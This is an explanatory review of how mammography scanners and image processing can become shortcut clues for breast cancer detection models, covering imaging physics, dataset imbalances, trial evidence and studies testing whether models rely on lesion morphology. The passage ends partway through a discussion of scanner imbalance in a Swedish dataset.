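# Scanner shortcuts in breast cancer detection models, and how to verify that a model depends on lesion morphology

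## How mammograms are made and how detection models read them

Mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast. Screening programmes offer it at regular intervals to women without symptoms, so that radiologists can find cancers while they are still small. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, report 2.3 million breast cancer diagnoses and 670,000 deaths worldwide in 2022. In Europe two radiologists normally read each screening examination, and some programmes have begun to add a detection model, a program trained on many past mammograms with known outcomes. The model gives each new image or examination a score that indicates how strongly it suggests cancer.

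A detection model learns whatever distinguishes the cancer images from the others in its training data. If most of the cancer images came from one machine, the model can use that machine's effect on the image to tell them apart fairly well, and it may score an image higher because of the machine that made it rather than signs of disease. Checking for this requires knowing something about how a machine affects its images and how a model turns pixels into a score.

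### From exposure to stored image

The radiographer first compresses the breast between a support table and a paddle, which lowers the dose and makes lesions easier to see. Most compressed breasts are between 20 and 100 mm thick. A thicker breast needs a longer exposure, which gives movement more time to blur the image, and higher X-ray energies, which reduce the contrast between tissues.

The energy of the X-ray beam depends on the tube's voltage, its anode (the metal target that gives off the X-rays) and the filter in front of it. Contrast is low because glandular tissue and many tumours absorb X-rays to nearly the same degree. After passing through the breast, the beam usually meets an anti-scatter grid, which stops X-rays that have strayed from a straight path, and then the detector. The grid and detector affect the sharpness of the image and the amount and texture of its noise. Some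 detectors first convert X-rays into light in a layer of phosphor, and *Figure of Image Quality and Information Capacity in Digital Mammography* attributes their poorer resolution mainly to blurring in that layer. Noise also depends on dose, which clinics set differently even on the same model of machine.

The machine then corrects for defective detector elements and uneven sensitivity. The result is the "for processing" image, whose range of pixel values is too wide for the eye to use. The manufacturer's software turns it into the "for presentation" image by narrowing that range, adjusting contrast, sharpening edges and suppressing noise. It also compensates for the breast being thicker near the chest wall than at its outer edge, which *Breast Imaging Physics in Mammography (Part II)* treats as the main purpose of processing. Each manufacturer has a proprietary method, usually with several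 versions and settings in use at once.

These steps can also affect measured breast density. In *Mammographic density assessed on paired raw and processed digital images*, four readers measured density on the raw and processed versions of the same mammograms. Overall, they found the breasts denser in the processed versions, though not consistently across readers and machines. They also noted thickened breast edges and faded tissue.

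Detection models generally work on processed images because developers cannot easily get unprocessed ones, which clinics rarely keep for long (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026, *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*). A model therefore receives an image that a manufacturer has tuned for human eyes, probably with some loss of information.

Two more traces remain in the stored file. Many images have a view marker burned into the pixels, a label near the breast that gives the side and the projection. The file also has a header in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, with fields for the machine's model, software version, dose level and processing settings. A model that takes only pixels does not receive the header, but an auditor needs it to identify the machine that made each image. The header is awkward to use because, as Mackenzie and colleagues found, manufacturers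 keep the processing settings in different fields, often as codes without a key. Mackenzie and colleagues also warn that even complete fields can contain errors.

The hardware and software shape the image together, so it makes sense to treat the machine, its detector, its settings and its processing as one unit, the scanner.

### Lesions and the signs radiologists use

Radiologists describe their findings using terms from BI-RADS, a reporting system of the American College of Radiology (ACR), most recently revised as v2025. Morphology is the visible form of an abnormality, and the morphological signs differ by type of lesion.

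A mass is a three-dimensional lesion with borders that bulge outward. Radiologists judge its shape, margin and density. A round mass with a sharply defined margin is likely to be benign, as *Educational Case* explains, whereas a dense mass with an irregular outline is more likely to be malignant. A spiculated margin, with fine lines running out from the mass, is also suspicious. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* reports that the new edition of BI-RADS dropped "microlobulated" as a margin and brought back "lobulated" as a shape, so labels from before and after the change do not match exactly. The same review reports only moderate agreement between readers on complex forms under the previous edition. Radiologists' descriptions are therefore a somewhat inconsistent reference for testing a model.

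Calcifications are specks of calcium compounds. They can indicate cancer, depending on their form and distribution, but are not cancer themselves. Popcorn-like or rod-like specks are usually benign, while fine, branching lines are suspicious. According to the ACR's *BI-RADS Summary Form Mammography* (2025), a segmental distribution, roughly a triangle pointing toward the nipple, suggests deposits in a duct and its branches. Form matters more than number. The Radiology Review, a teaching site, advises biopsy for suspicious forms even when there are fewer than five specks.

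In architectural distortion, thin straight lines radiate from a point or the edge of the glandular tissue looks pulled in, but there is no definite mass. An asymmetry is an area of glandular tissue in one breast that does not meet the definition of a mass, usually with inward-curving borders and fat mixed in. *Mammographic Breast Asymmetry* reports asymmetries in about 3% of examinations, most of them benign. Radiologists identify a global asymmetry by comparing the area with the same area of the other breast, so it cannot be identified from a single image.

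A scanner's image processing affects the features used for diagnosis. Tumours tend to have fuzzy or spiculated edges and cysts sharp ones, but Goldring and colleagues point out that sharpening or blurring can make the two look more alike, and can make some areas resemble small calcifications. A change of scanner can therefore alter the apparent form of the same lesion.

### From patches to an examination score

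Most of the models discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters over an image and combine the responses in layers. A cancer may fill only a tiny part of a mammogram, so developers often train in two stages. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023), a study funded by the company Whiterabbit AI, describes a typical example. The researchers started with a network trained on everyday photographs and first trained it on patches of 512 by 512 pixels. The cancer patches were centred on the region of interest, the part of the image that a radiologist had marked as suspicious, and the others came from random places in breasts without cancer. They then trained the network on whole images at roughly half the original resolution.

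*Deep Learning to Improve Breast Cancer Early Detection on Screening Mammography* (2017) is an early account of how to extend a patch classifier to whole images. The patch classifier *f* sweeps across the mammogram *M* and produces a grid of outputs, which further layers *g* turn into one prediction for the image. The whole-image classifier is therefore *h(M) = g(f(M))*. It can then train on other datasets with only one label per image, which saves the expense of marking lesions.

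In the second stage of training, the label applies to the whole image, and nothing ties the model's score to the lesion. Any feature that predicts the label will reduce the training error, wherever it appears in the image. Training on patches only partly prevents this, because a patch that contains a lesion also contains the scanner's contrast, noise and sharpness.

The benefit of patch training depends on the images. Petrini and Kim (2025) compared networks with and without it in *A Comprehensive Study of Transfer Learning, Resolution Reduction, and Multi-View Classification*. They report results as AUC, a measure of how well scores separate two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On digital mammograms, the best network with patch training reached 0.851 and the best without it reached 0.813. On digitised film, the two were practically equal, at 0.833 and 0.831. The labels for the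 digital set came from radiologists' assessments rather than biopsies, so its figures measure agreement with radiologists more than detection of proven cancer.

A standard examination has four images, two projections of each breast. Tsue and colleagues averaged the two image scores for each breast and used the higher average as the examination score. If the left breast's images score 0.10 and 0.20 and the right breast's score 0.50 and 0.70, the averages are 0.15 and 0.60, and the examination scores 0.60. Averaging halves the contribution of a lesion that is visible in only one projection. But if a scanner raises all four image scores by the same amount, such as 0.05, the examination score rises by that full amount.

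Other designs combine the images earlier. Petrini and Kim found that a network that processed both projections of a breast together reached an AUC of 0.851 on the digital set, compared with 0.802 for averaging separate scores. *Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model with Differentiable Subset Sampling* (2026) describes a design that also takes both projections, uses a low-resolution overview to help select informative patches, and learns from the text of radiology reports. Transpara, a commercial system, scores individual lesions. The version evaluated in *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* gives each examination the score of its most suspicious lesion and does not use earlier examinations.

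### Measures of performance

Suppose that 1,000 women attend screening and 8 of them have cancer. The programme sets a threshold and flags every examination that scores above it. If this flags 6 of the women with cancer and 15 of the 992 without, then:

- sensitivity, the share of cancers flagged, is 6/8, or 75%;
- specificity, the share of women without cancer who are not flagged, is 977/992, or 98.5%;
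- the recall rate, the share of all screened women flagged for further tests, is 21/1,000, or 2.1%.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cancer, and computing it requires no threshold. The example's 8 cancers and 992 non-cancers form 7,936 pairs. If the cancer scores higher in 7,142 of them, the AUC is 0.90.

If a software update raises every score by the same amount, the order of the scores does not change and neither does the AUC, so a programme that monitors only the AUC would miss the update's effect. At the old threshold, however, the model might now flag 7 of the women with cancer and 60 of those without, which triples the recall rate to 6.7%.

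### Shortcuts and acquisition shifts

The update in that example is an acquisition shift, a change in how the images are made while the women and their disease stay the same. A shortcut, by contrast, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the disease.

Tsue and colleagues isolated a shortcut by removing all breast tissue from their images and training a model to predict cancer from the view markers alone. On examinations from an American hospital, the model reached an AUC of 0.691 (95% confidence interval 0.644 to 0.736). At that hospital, images without markers were about twice as likely as images with them to come from examinations with cancer. On British examinations, where this difference was slight, the AUC was only 0.542.

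A model can rely on a shortcut even when its data don't shift. As long as it stays at the same hospital with the same machines and habits, the false clue keeps predicting cancer, and using it improves the model's score on local data. A shift can also affect a model that never used the scanner as a clue. Such a model may have learned what a spiculated margin looks like at one level of sharpness, and its scores can move when an upgrade changes that level. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a study in which a model recalled about four times as many women after an upgrade whose effect was hardly visible to the eye. That increase alone doesn't show whether the model had learned a shortcut, so an auditor has to check for shortcuts and sensitivity to shift separately.

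### The MASAI trial and what it can vouch for

The strongest clinical evidence for such software comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial used Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). One radiologist read the examinations that the software rated as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it rated as high risk. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. As of early 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

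The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI support was at most 20% higher, and the upper limit is just within that margin. The interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial does not establish the 12% reduction that news coverage emphasized.

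Sensitivity rose from 73.8% without AI support to 80.5% with it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain came from extra cancers found at screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers numbered 82 and 93, a difference of 11. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. It also credits the software with a 44% cut in reading workload.

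A screening programme could reasonably argue from these results that it doesn't matter what the model looks at. Women in the AI group did at least as well by the trial's main measure, and radiologists cannot always explain their own judgements either. This is a good argument if a clinic has the same equipment, model version and reading routine as the trial, because a randomised comparison of outcomes is then more useful than any explanation of the score.

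The argument is weaker when the equipment differs. According to its investigators, MASAI used one type of mammography device and one AI system in one country. If the model had learned to score images from some makes of scanner higher than others, using a single type of device would raise or lower most scores together, and a threshold suited to that device would compensate. The trial could therefore have had much the same results whether or not the model depended on the scanner. At least one radiologist also read every examination, so the outcomes reflect the combined performance of the software and the radiologists.

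The equipment also changes over time. Nearly five years passed between the trial's first enrolment and its main result, while some of the scanner software versions in Mackenzie and colleagues' audit were in use for only a year or two. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, has called for continuous monitoring wherever programmes introduce AI. More varied evidence may come from England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million trial, launched in November 2026, will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. How much it adds on this point will depend on whether the researchers publish the results by scanner.

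## How a scanner becomes a clue to cancer

A scanner can become a clue to cancer only under two conditions. It must leave a trace in the image that lets a model identify it, and the training images from some scanners must include a larger share of cancers than those from others. If every scanner's images had the same share of cancers, identifying the scanner wouldn't help the model predict the label, so training wouldn't favour using it.

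### What the scanner is worth in training

Suppose a training set holds 10,000 examinations from scanner A, 50 of them with cancer, and 10,000 from scanner B, 200 of them with cancer. The odds of cancer (cancers divided by non-cancers) are 50/9,950, or 0.0050, on scanner A and 200/9,800, or 0.0204, on scanner B. The odds ratio for scanner B relative to scanner A is about 4.06.

Detection models usually compute in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and convert the result to a probability at the end. Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds. In this training set, the odds of cancer are 4.06 times as high for an examination from scanner B as for one from scanner A, so its log-odds are about 1.4 higher before the model uses any information about the breast. Ranking the 20,000 examinations by scanner alone would give an AUC of 0.65.

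Training adjusts the model to reduce its error, usually measured as cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. A model that assigns every examination a 1.25% probability of cancer, the overall rate, has an error of 0.0672. If it instead assigns 0.5% to examinations from scanner A and 2% to those from scanner B, the error falls by about 3.6%, to 0.0648, without the model using any information about lesions.

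The clue makes the most difference when the lesion is faint. Suppose the visible signs justify a 10% probability of cancer on scanner A. If scanner B adds 1.4 to the log-odds, the same signs justify 31% there. For an obvious mass that justifies 99% on scanner A, the same addition gives 99.8%, which hardly changes the error. Many cancers found at screening are small and subtle, so knowing the scanner could improve the predictions substantially.

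The scanner is probably also easier to learn than the disease. Its contrast and noise cover the whole image and appear in all 10,000 examinations from that scanner, with or without cancer. The 250 cancers differ in form and position, and can lose fine detail when developers shrink the images for training.

The 31% is correct for the training data, where a faint finding on scanner B is more likely to be cancer than one on scanner A. It becomes an error when the model is used at a clinic that examines similar women on both scanners. With a single threshold, the clinic would recall too many healthy women examined on scanner B, miss too many cancers on scanner A, or both.

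### How cancers become unevenly spread across scanners

Fewer than 1 in 100 women at a typical screening round have cancer, so developers often use collections with extra cancers. The Radiological Society of North America, for example, raised the share to 4% in the dataset for its detection challenge, about five times the population rate (RSNA, 2022). A link between cancer and scanner appears when the extra cancers come from different hospitals than the other examinations, or when a developer pools collections with different shares of cancer. Adding cancers creates no link if they come from the same machines in the same proportions as the other examinations.

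In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) looked for such links in six public mammography datasets. They trained simple classifiers on information that should have no diagnostic value, such as the image's dimensions, and treated an AUC of 0.60 or more as a reason to stop and investigate. One of the six, the Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD), has two parts. In one part, 50.9% of the breasts had malignant lesions, and in the other, 98.4% did. A breast's part alone predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.775.

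A model that receives only pixels isn't given the part of CMMD an image belongs to, but it may be able to infer it. Four simple measures of sharpness and contrast predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.628 across all of CMMD and 0.581 within the more balanced part. Both figures come from single runs, so the difference could partly be chance. Settings or the mix of cases might also explain it, but the make of the machine can't, since Goldring and colleagues note that all of CMMD comes from one model of GE machine.

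The clearest result came from a Saudi dataset, KAU-BCMD, whose labels are radiologists' assessments. No suspicious image had the same dimensions as any negative one, and in a public copy the dimensions alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.979. After Toufah and colleagues resized all the images to 224 by 224 pixels, texture still predicted it with an AUC of 0.847. They suspect that someone exported or cropped the two groups separately, but could not confirm it. Resizing evidently does not remove the traces of an export step, which a model could exploit in the same way as a scanner's.

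The three researchers work for a company that develops mammography software and has a patent pending on checks of this kind, but they published their code and results, including results for the datasets that passed. On INbreast, for example, image dimensions gave an AUC of only 0.486. They did not measure how much a detection model would gain from any of these clues.

Diagnostic clinics are another source of imbalance. They examine women with symptoms or a suspicious screening result, so cancer is much more common there. At the American hospital that Tsue and colleagues studied, 10.2% of diagnostic examinations and 0.9% of screening examinations had cancer. If the diagnostic clinic has newer machines than the screening units, newer machines will be correlated with cancer in a training set that combines images from both.

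Replacing equipment has a similar effect if the share of cancers in the dataset also changes over time. This can happen simply because normal results take longer to confirm than cancers. A biopsy can confirm a cancer within weeks, but in Britain, as Goldring and colleagues point out, a normal result remains provisional until the woman's next screening three years later. A dataset that adds each examination once its label is settled will therefore have too many cancers among its most recent examinations, which also used the newest software.

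CMMD may contain an imbalance of this kind. Within its more balanced part, the serial number in the patient's identifier predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.993, because long runs of consecutive records have the same diagnosis. If the numbers follow the date of examination, any change to the machine's settings between runs would be a clue to the diagnosis. Toufah and colleagues checked the serial numbers after seeing their other results, and they did not test whether the images change along with the numbers.

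The imbalance is most extreme when a developer has many normal examinations but few cancers, and adds cancer cases from another source. Every image from that source is then positive, so a model that recognises the source can label all of them correctly without detecting any lesions.

### How recognisable scanners are

Models can identify scanners well from the image alone. Tsue and colleagues trained a network to distinguish mammograms from two Hologic scanner models, with an AUC of 0.978. In breast MRI, *Reverse Engineering Breast MRIs* (2023) reports accuracy above 97% for the manufacturer, the scanner model and the magnet strength. However, different scanners usually examine different women, so these classifiers might partly rely on differences between the women. Pathology allows a cleaner test because laboratories can scan the same slide on several machines. *Pathology Foundation Models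 are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested five models on slides scanned this way, and the features of four visibly grouped the images by scanner rather than by specimen. Mammography has no close equivalent, because repeating a woman's examination on several machines would expose her to more radiation.

A model might distinguish more scanners than the number of manufacturers suggests. Mackenzie and colleagues asked 35 British medical physics services for header data from routine quality checks, and 28 replied. Their data covered 498 mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024.

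| Model | Systems | Software versions | Processing versions or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 |
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 |
| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 |

Other settings varied too. Siemens systems ran at 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard dose, with only about a third at the standard. All the Hologic 3Dimensions systems had a linear anti-scatter grid, while 78% of the Selenia Dimensions had a cellular one. Some settings were unique to one clinic. Each of the five clinics with Fujifilm systems had its own processing, and one clinic with Siemens systems had a processing setting named after it. A model that recognises such processing also identifies the clinic, and can use the share of cancers that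 clinic contributed as a clue.

Mackenzie and colleagues also followed 26 Hologic systems from 2011 to 2024. Two to six software versions were in use at any one time, and one version was used for ten years. Even a training set from a single manufacturer is therefore likely to contain images from several versions.

The audit used header data from images of a phantom, a test object with breast-like structures. It did not measure differences in women's mammograms or effects on AI, and two settings with different names may produce images that no model could tell apart. The team also compared images by eye for a few systems. One Fujifilm machine imaged the same phantom twice, five months apart, at nearly the same exposure. The second image, taken after an update to the machine's software and processing, had visibly higher contrast.

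Goldring and colleagues examined the same problem in a dataset of the kind developers use for training. They selected 40,000 women from OPTIMAM, a database of British screening mammograms, using examinations from 2016 to 2022. They deliberately included many cancers, and about 20% of the women had a malignant lesion. Hologic machines made 71.3% of the studies, Siemens machines 21.4% and GE machines 7.3%. One combination of Hologic software accounted for 45.8% of all studies, while most other versions accounted for less than 3% each.

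Such uneven numbers make accidental links between software version and cancer more likely. One Hologic version appeared in only 136 studies, and in a group that small the share of cancers can differ noticeably from the average by chance. Goldring and colleagues tabulate software versions and cancer outcomes separately, so their figures do not show whether any version had an unusual share of cancers. They also worked from header data and caution that most software updates change only the interface or security. Processing settings probably matter more. *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density*, which also used OPTIMAM, roughly balanced its Hologic and Siemens training images by processing version as a precaution.

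### When a screening programme imports cancers

*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, July 2026) tested what happens when a developer adds cancers from elsewhere to local screening data. The study started with 5,997 examinations from Newfoundland's screening programme, 149 of which radiologists had judged suspicious enough for recall. (The paper gives this as 1.29%, but 149 of 5,997 is 2.5%.) The imported cases came from CMMD and from CBIS-DDSM, an American collection of digitised film mammograms. Both consist of biopsied lesions, benign as well as malignant, and neither includes normal screening examinations.

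The researchers preprocessed all images the same way. They scaled each image's pixel values to the same range, isolated the breast, removed labels and markers, and flipped right breasts so that all images faced the same direction. The model used an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features. Other researchers had already trained this encoder on mammograms. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained only a final linear layer, which combines the features into a score. They tested every version of the model on the same 20% of local patients, whom they had kept out of training.

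| Training data | AUC on local test set (95% confidence interval) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 0.737 (0.686 to 0.785) | 0.66 |
| Local and CMMD positives | 0.644 (0.582 to 0.703) | 0.55 |
| Local and CBIS-DDSM positives | 0.640 (0.576 to 0.695) | 0.55 |
| Local and both | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.684) | 0.53 |

The imported cases were meant to improve the model's performance on this task, but they made it worse. All three falls in AUC were statistically significant, although the test treated the four images of each examination as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Sensitivity at a fixed threshold also fell, while specificity stayed between 0.63 and 0.66.

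The team then kept the same frozen encoder and preprocessing but trained the final layer to predict which of the three datasets an image came from. The retrained layer did so almost perfectly, with a mean AUC of 0.9998 across the datasets. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the imported positives had shifted the model toward detecting an image's source rather than disease. They argue that a shortage of positives or a poor threshold could not explain why every mixed version did worse.

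The dataset-origin result is good evidence that a model can still distinguish images from different sources after identical preprocessing, but weaker evidence that it does so by detecting the scanner. CBIS-DDSM is easy to distinguish from the others because it is scanned film, with grain and digitisation marks that no digital machine produces. The two digital datasets were also almost completely separable, but the classifier could have used differences unrelated to the machines. One dataset consists mostly of normal screening examinations from Canada and the other of biopsied lesions from China, and breast density may also differ between the two populations.

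The encoder was frozen, so its features contained information about origin without any adaptation to these datasets, but that doesn't mean the cancer model used it. There was also no comparison with an untrained encoder or the raw pixels, the controls that *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) applies to brain scans. Training the whole network might increase or decrease the model's reliance on the source.

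The strongest evidence against the team's explanation comes from its own supplementary test, in which the researchers ran the mixed models on sets that included imported positives but only local negatives. A model that had learned to treat foreign-looking images as positive should have ranked nearly every imported case above the local negatives. Imported cases probably made up most of the positives, so the AUC should have been above 0.9. The three mixed models reached only 0.648 to 0.653, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had mainly learned to recognise the source.

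A simpler explanation for much of the fall may be that adding CMMD left few local positives in each training batch. Each batch of 80 images contained exactly 20 positives, and in the local-only version all 20 came from Newfoundland. If the sampling drew evenly from all available positives, roughly one to three of the 20 would have been local after CMMD was added. The model would then have learned mostly from lesions that had led to a biopsy, and been tested on subtler findings that had led to a recall. This difference could lower its performance even if the model did not use any information about the scanner.

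A better test would import normal examinations as well as positives from the same outside machines. This would break the link between source and label while keeping the unfamiliar images in the training set. If the AUC recovered, the shortcut explanation would be much more convincing. Neither imported collection contains the normal examinations this test needs.

### Correlations planted on purpose

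Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by creating the false correlation themselves. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) did this with breast MRI scans of more than 900 women with invasive cancer from one American hospital. An MRI scan consists of many slices, and the task was to classify each slice by whether it contained tumour. The researchers left out the slices next to a tumour, where the label would be unclear.

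The hospital had scanners with magnet strengths of 1.5 and 3 tesla. In one experiment, all the tumour slices in the training data came from 1.5-tesla scanners and all the tumour-free slices came from 3-tesla scanners. The validation data, which Won and colleagues used to choose the best version of each model, had the same correlation. The test data came from randomly selected patients and lacked this correlation. They trained two common types of network, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), and repeated the procedure with other properties in place of magnet strength.

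| Property linked to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (three baseline sets) | 0.71 to 0.79 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Magnet strength | 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Vertical flip | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| Menopausal status | 0.71 to 0.85 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.77 |

Both networks learned to identify magnet strength almost perfectly, even though the two kinds of image look the same to the eye. They also learned to detect whether the researchers had flipped an image upside down. Once the correlation was gone, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, roughly 25 percentage points below the baseline. Won and colleagues repeated these two experiments ten times with different patients. Each time, validation accuracy approached 100% within the first few passes through the data while test accuracy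 stayed near 50%, so a developer who saw only the validation results would have thought the model was excellent.

In the reviews published with Won and colleagues' paper, one reviewer objected that the experiments were hard to compare because they used different numbers of images, and another criticised the lack of statistical analysis. The difference in image numbers does not undermine the result for magnet strength, because that experiment used 9,562 training images, while the smallest baseline used 6,490 and still reached a test accuracy of 0.77 to 0.79.

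The planted correlation was complete for every property, so ethnicity and menopausal status predicted the training labels as well as magnet strength did. They had much less effect on test accuracy, probably because they are harder to recognise in a slice, although the number of patients also varied between experiments. This fits the two conditions, since even a perfect association does little damage if the model can't easily detect the property.

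The fall was also so large because the correlation was complete. The clue matched the label in every training example, so training did not push the networks to learn what a tumour looks like. In the invented example with scanners A and B, 50 cancers come from the "safe" scanner and 9,800 examinations without cancer come from the "risky" one. A model that relied on the scanner alone would get these wrong, and training would push it to use the lesion as well. In mammography, a scanner shortcut is therefore more likely to shift the scores up or down than to reduce the model to guessing, and this makes the shortcut easier to miss.

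## Which surrounding tissue counts as legitimate evidence

A cancer can pull in tissue, thicken the skin or draw the nipple inward well beyond the marked region of interest, so a model can find real signs of disease outside the lesion. The same pixels also contain scanner noise, which a model can use as a shortcut. An auditor who suspects this shortcut might start by checking whether the model's score depends on parts of the image outside the lesion, but that dependence alone doesn't prove a fault.

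### Four kinds of evidence outside the lesion

A tumour can affect the tissue around it, causing architectural distortion or changes in the skin or nipple. These signs can have other causes, including surgical scars, but few people would object to a model using them.

Other evidence comes from comparing the breast with the opposite one or with an earlier image. Some detection systems are designed to make such comparisons. The commercial product MammoScreen, for example, uses asymmetry between views, according to *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening*. Earlier images also make a large difference to radiologists. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) selected 120 Norwegian examinations that two models had placed in their top 5% but that were not followed by cancer within six years. Two radiologists, who knew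 throughout that the women had no cancer, judged 93% of the examinations negative when they had earlier images for comparison, but only 58% when they did not.

The scanner is more likely to distort a comparison with an earlier image than a comparison between the two breasts. Clinics normally image both breasts on the same machine on the same day, so much of the machine's effect cancels out. An earlier image may come from a machine that the clinic has since replaced or updated, and a model could treat the resulting difference in the images as a change in the breast.

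Dense tissue and certain tissue patterns are signs of raised risk. Eriksson, Li and colleagues estimated in *A comprehensive tool for measuring mammographic density changes over time* (2018) that the odds of breast cancer rise by a factor of about 1.6 with each standard deviation increase in density. Still, most women with dense breasts do not have cancer at any given screening. Dense tissue also hides lesions, so an image that looks clear is less trustworthy when the breast is dense.

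Traces of the machine make up the rest, along with view markers and signs of how someone exported the file.

These kinds of evidence can overlap in the image, so an auditor who wants to know which of them a model uses has to vary one while holding the others constant.

### What the rest of the breast reveals

Radiologists sometimes sense that a mammogram is abnormal before they find a lesion. *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) tested this by showing 23 readers 200 images of single breasts for half a second each. The readers rated from 0 to 100 whether they would recall the woman. One of the five groups of 40 images was normal, and the team compared the other four with it.

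The median AUC was 0.81 for visible cancers, about 0.65 for the healthy breast of women with cancer in the other breast, and 0.555 for images taken two years before diagnosis, with no visible sign of cancer. On these earlier images, 20 of the 23 readers did better than chance.

The figure of 0.555 is small. The statistical test treated the readers as the sample, and all of them saw images of the same 40 women, so the result generalizes better to other radiologists than to other women. It did hold when the two highest-rated images were removed, and measured density did not differ significantly between the groups. The result for the opposite breast is more persuasive because the effect is larger and the image contains no known lesion.

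Different machines are an unlikely explanation. Brennan and colleagues report the same original size, 4915 by 5355 pixels, for all the mammograms, which suggests that one type of machine made them. The normal images were also earlier screening images, so the pre-diagnosis images were not being compared with newer ones.

Detection models also give some breasts higher scores years before diagnosis, but these scores may reflect the future lesion rather than the tissue around it. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) studied 281 women whose cancers were found at screening and who had attended the two previous rounds. A commercial model placed 43 of them in its top 10% at both earlier rounds, and a Norwegian research model placed 47. Four years before diagnosis, the models' marks were at the site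 of the later cancer in 61% and 57% of these cases, respectively.

Four years ahead, radiologists who knew where each cancer would appear often saw nothing there, even in the cases the models marked correctly (39% of these for the commercial model and 48% for the research model). An auditor who compared the marks with visible lesions would count these cases as dependence on surrounding tissue, but the models may have detected lesions too faint for the radiologists to see. In the other cases, about four in ten, the models marked a different site, and the high score could have come from benign calcifications, signs of risk or chance.

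All the women in this study attended one hospital, which used a single Siemens model throughout, so differences between makes cannot explain the result. Software updates could have shifted the scores between 2008 and 2018, but they would not have put marks where cancers later appeared. The main limitation is that the study included only women with two high scores in a row, so its percentages do not apply to cancers in general.

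Comparing the two breasts of the same woman controls for the scanner even better. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI Mammography Platform Shows Promising Results for Detecting Subclinical Breast Cancer* describes a study, led by Solveig Hofvind of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, of more than 116,000 women. The breast that later developed cancer scored twice as high on average as the other breast at the first of three screening rounds, and 16 times as high at the third. This comparison also cancels out any risk that both breasts share, so it cannot show how much general density or tissue pattern contributes to the score.

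### How much of an early signal could be the scanner

Two studies published in the journal *Radiology* in June 2026 followed scores over longer periods. In one of them, Fredrik Strand and colleagues ran three commercial detection products on 88,963 mammograms from 31,394 Swedish women, 38.5% of whom had a cancer diagnosis, as RSNA's *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026) reports. The researchers set the specificity at 90%, so a score with no information about future cancer would flag 10% of the women who later developed it. AuntMinnie's *AI may provide early breast cancer alerts from mammograms* gives the actual shares:

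| Time before diagnosis | Vara | Lunit | MammoScreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12.7% | 13.8% | 17.0% |
| 6 years | 19.0% | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| 4 years | 24.2% | 23.3% | 25.2% |

Ten years before diagnosis, the products flagged 2.7 to 7.0 percentage points more than chance. The scores also did better than density alone. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study*, reports AUCs of 0.60 to 0.64 for the scores five to six years before diagnosis, compared with 0.57 for density. One to two years before diagnosis, the scores had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.76, compared with 0.62 for density.

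The scanner may have contributed to the ten-year figures. The mammograms came from the Swedish database VAI-B. Cossío, Schurz and colleagues (2023), in *VAI-B*, explain that its builders chose about five healthy women for each woman with cancer and balanced the two groups for age and examination year. They did not balance them for scanner. In a sample from the same database, used by Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, 38.7% of the women with cancer had Philips images, compared with 19.4% of the healthy women. The rest had GE images.

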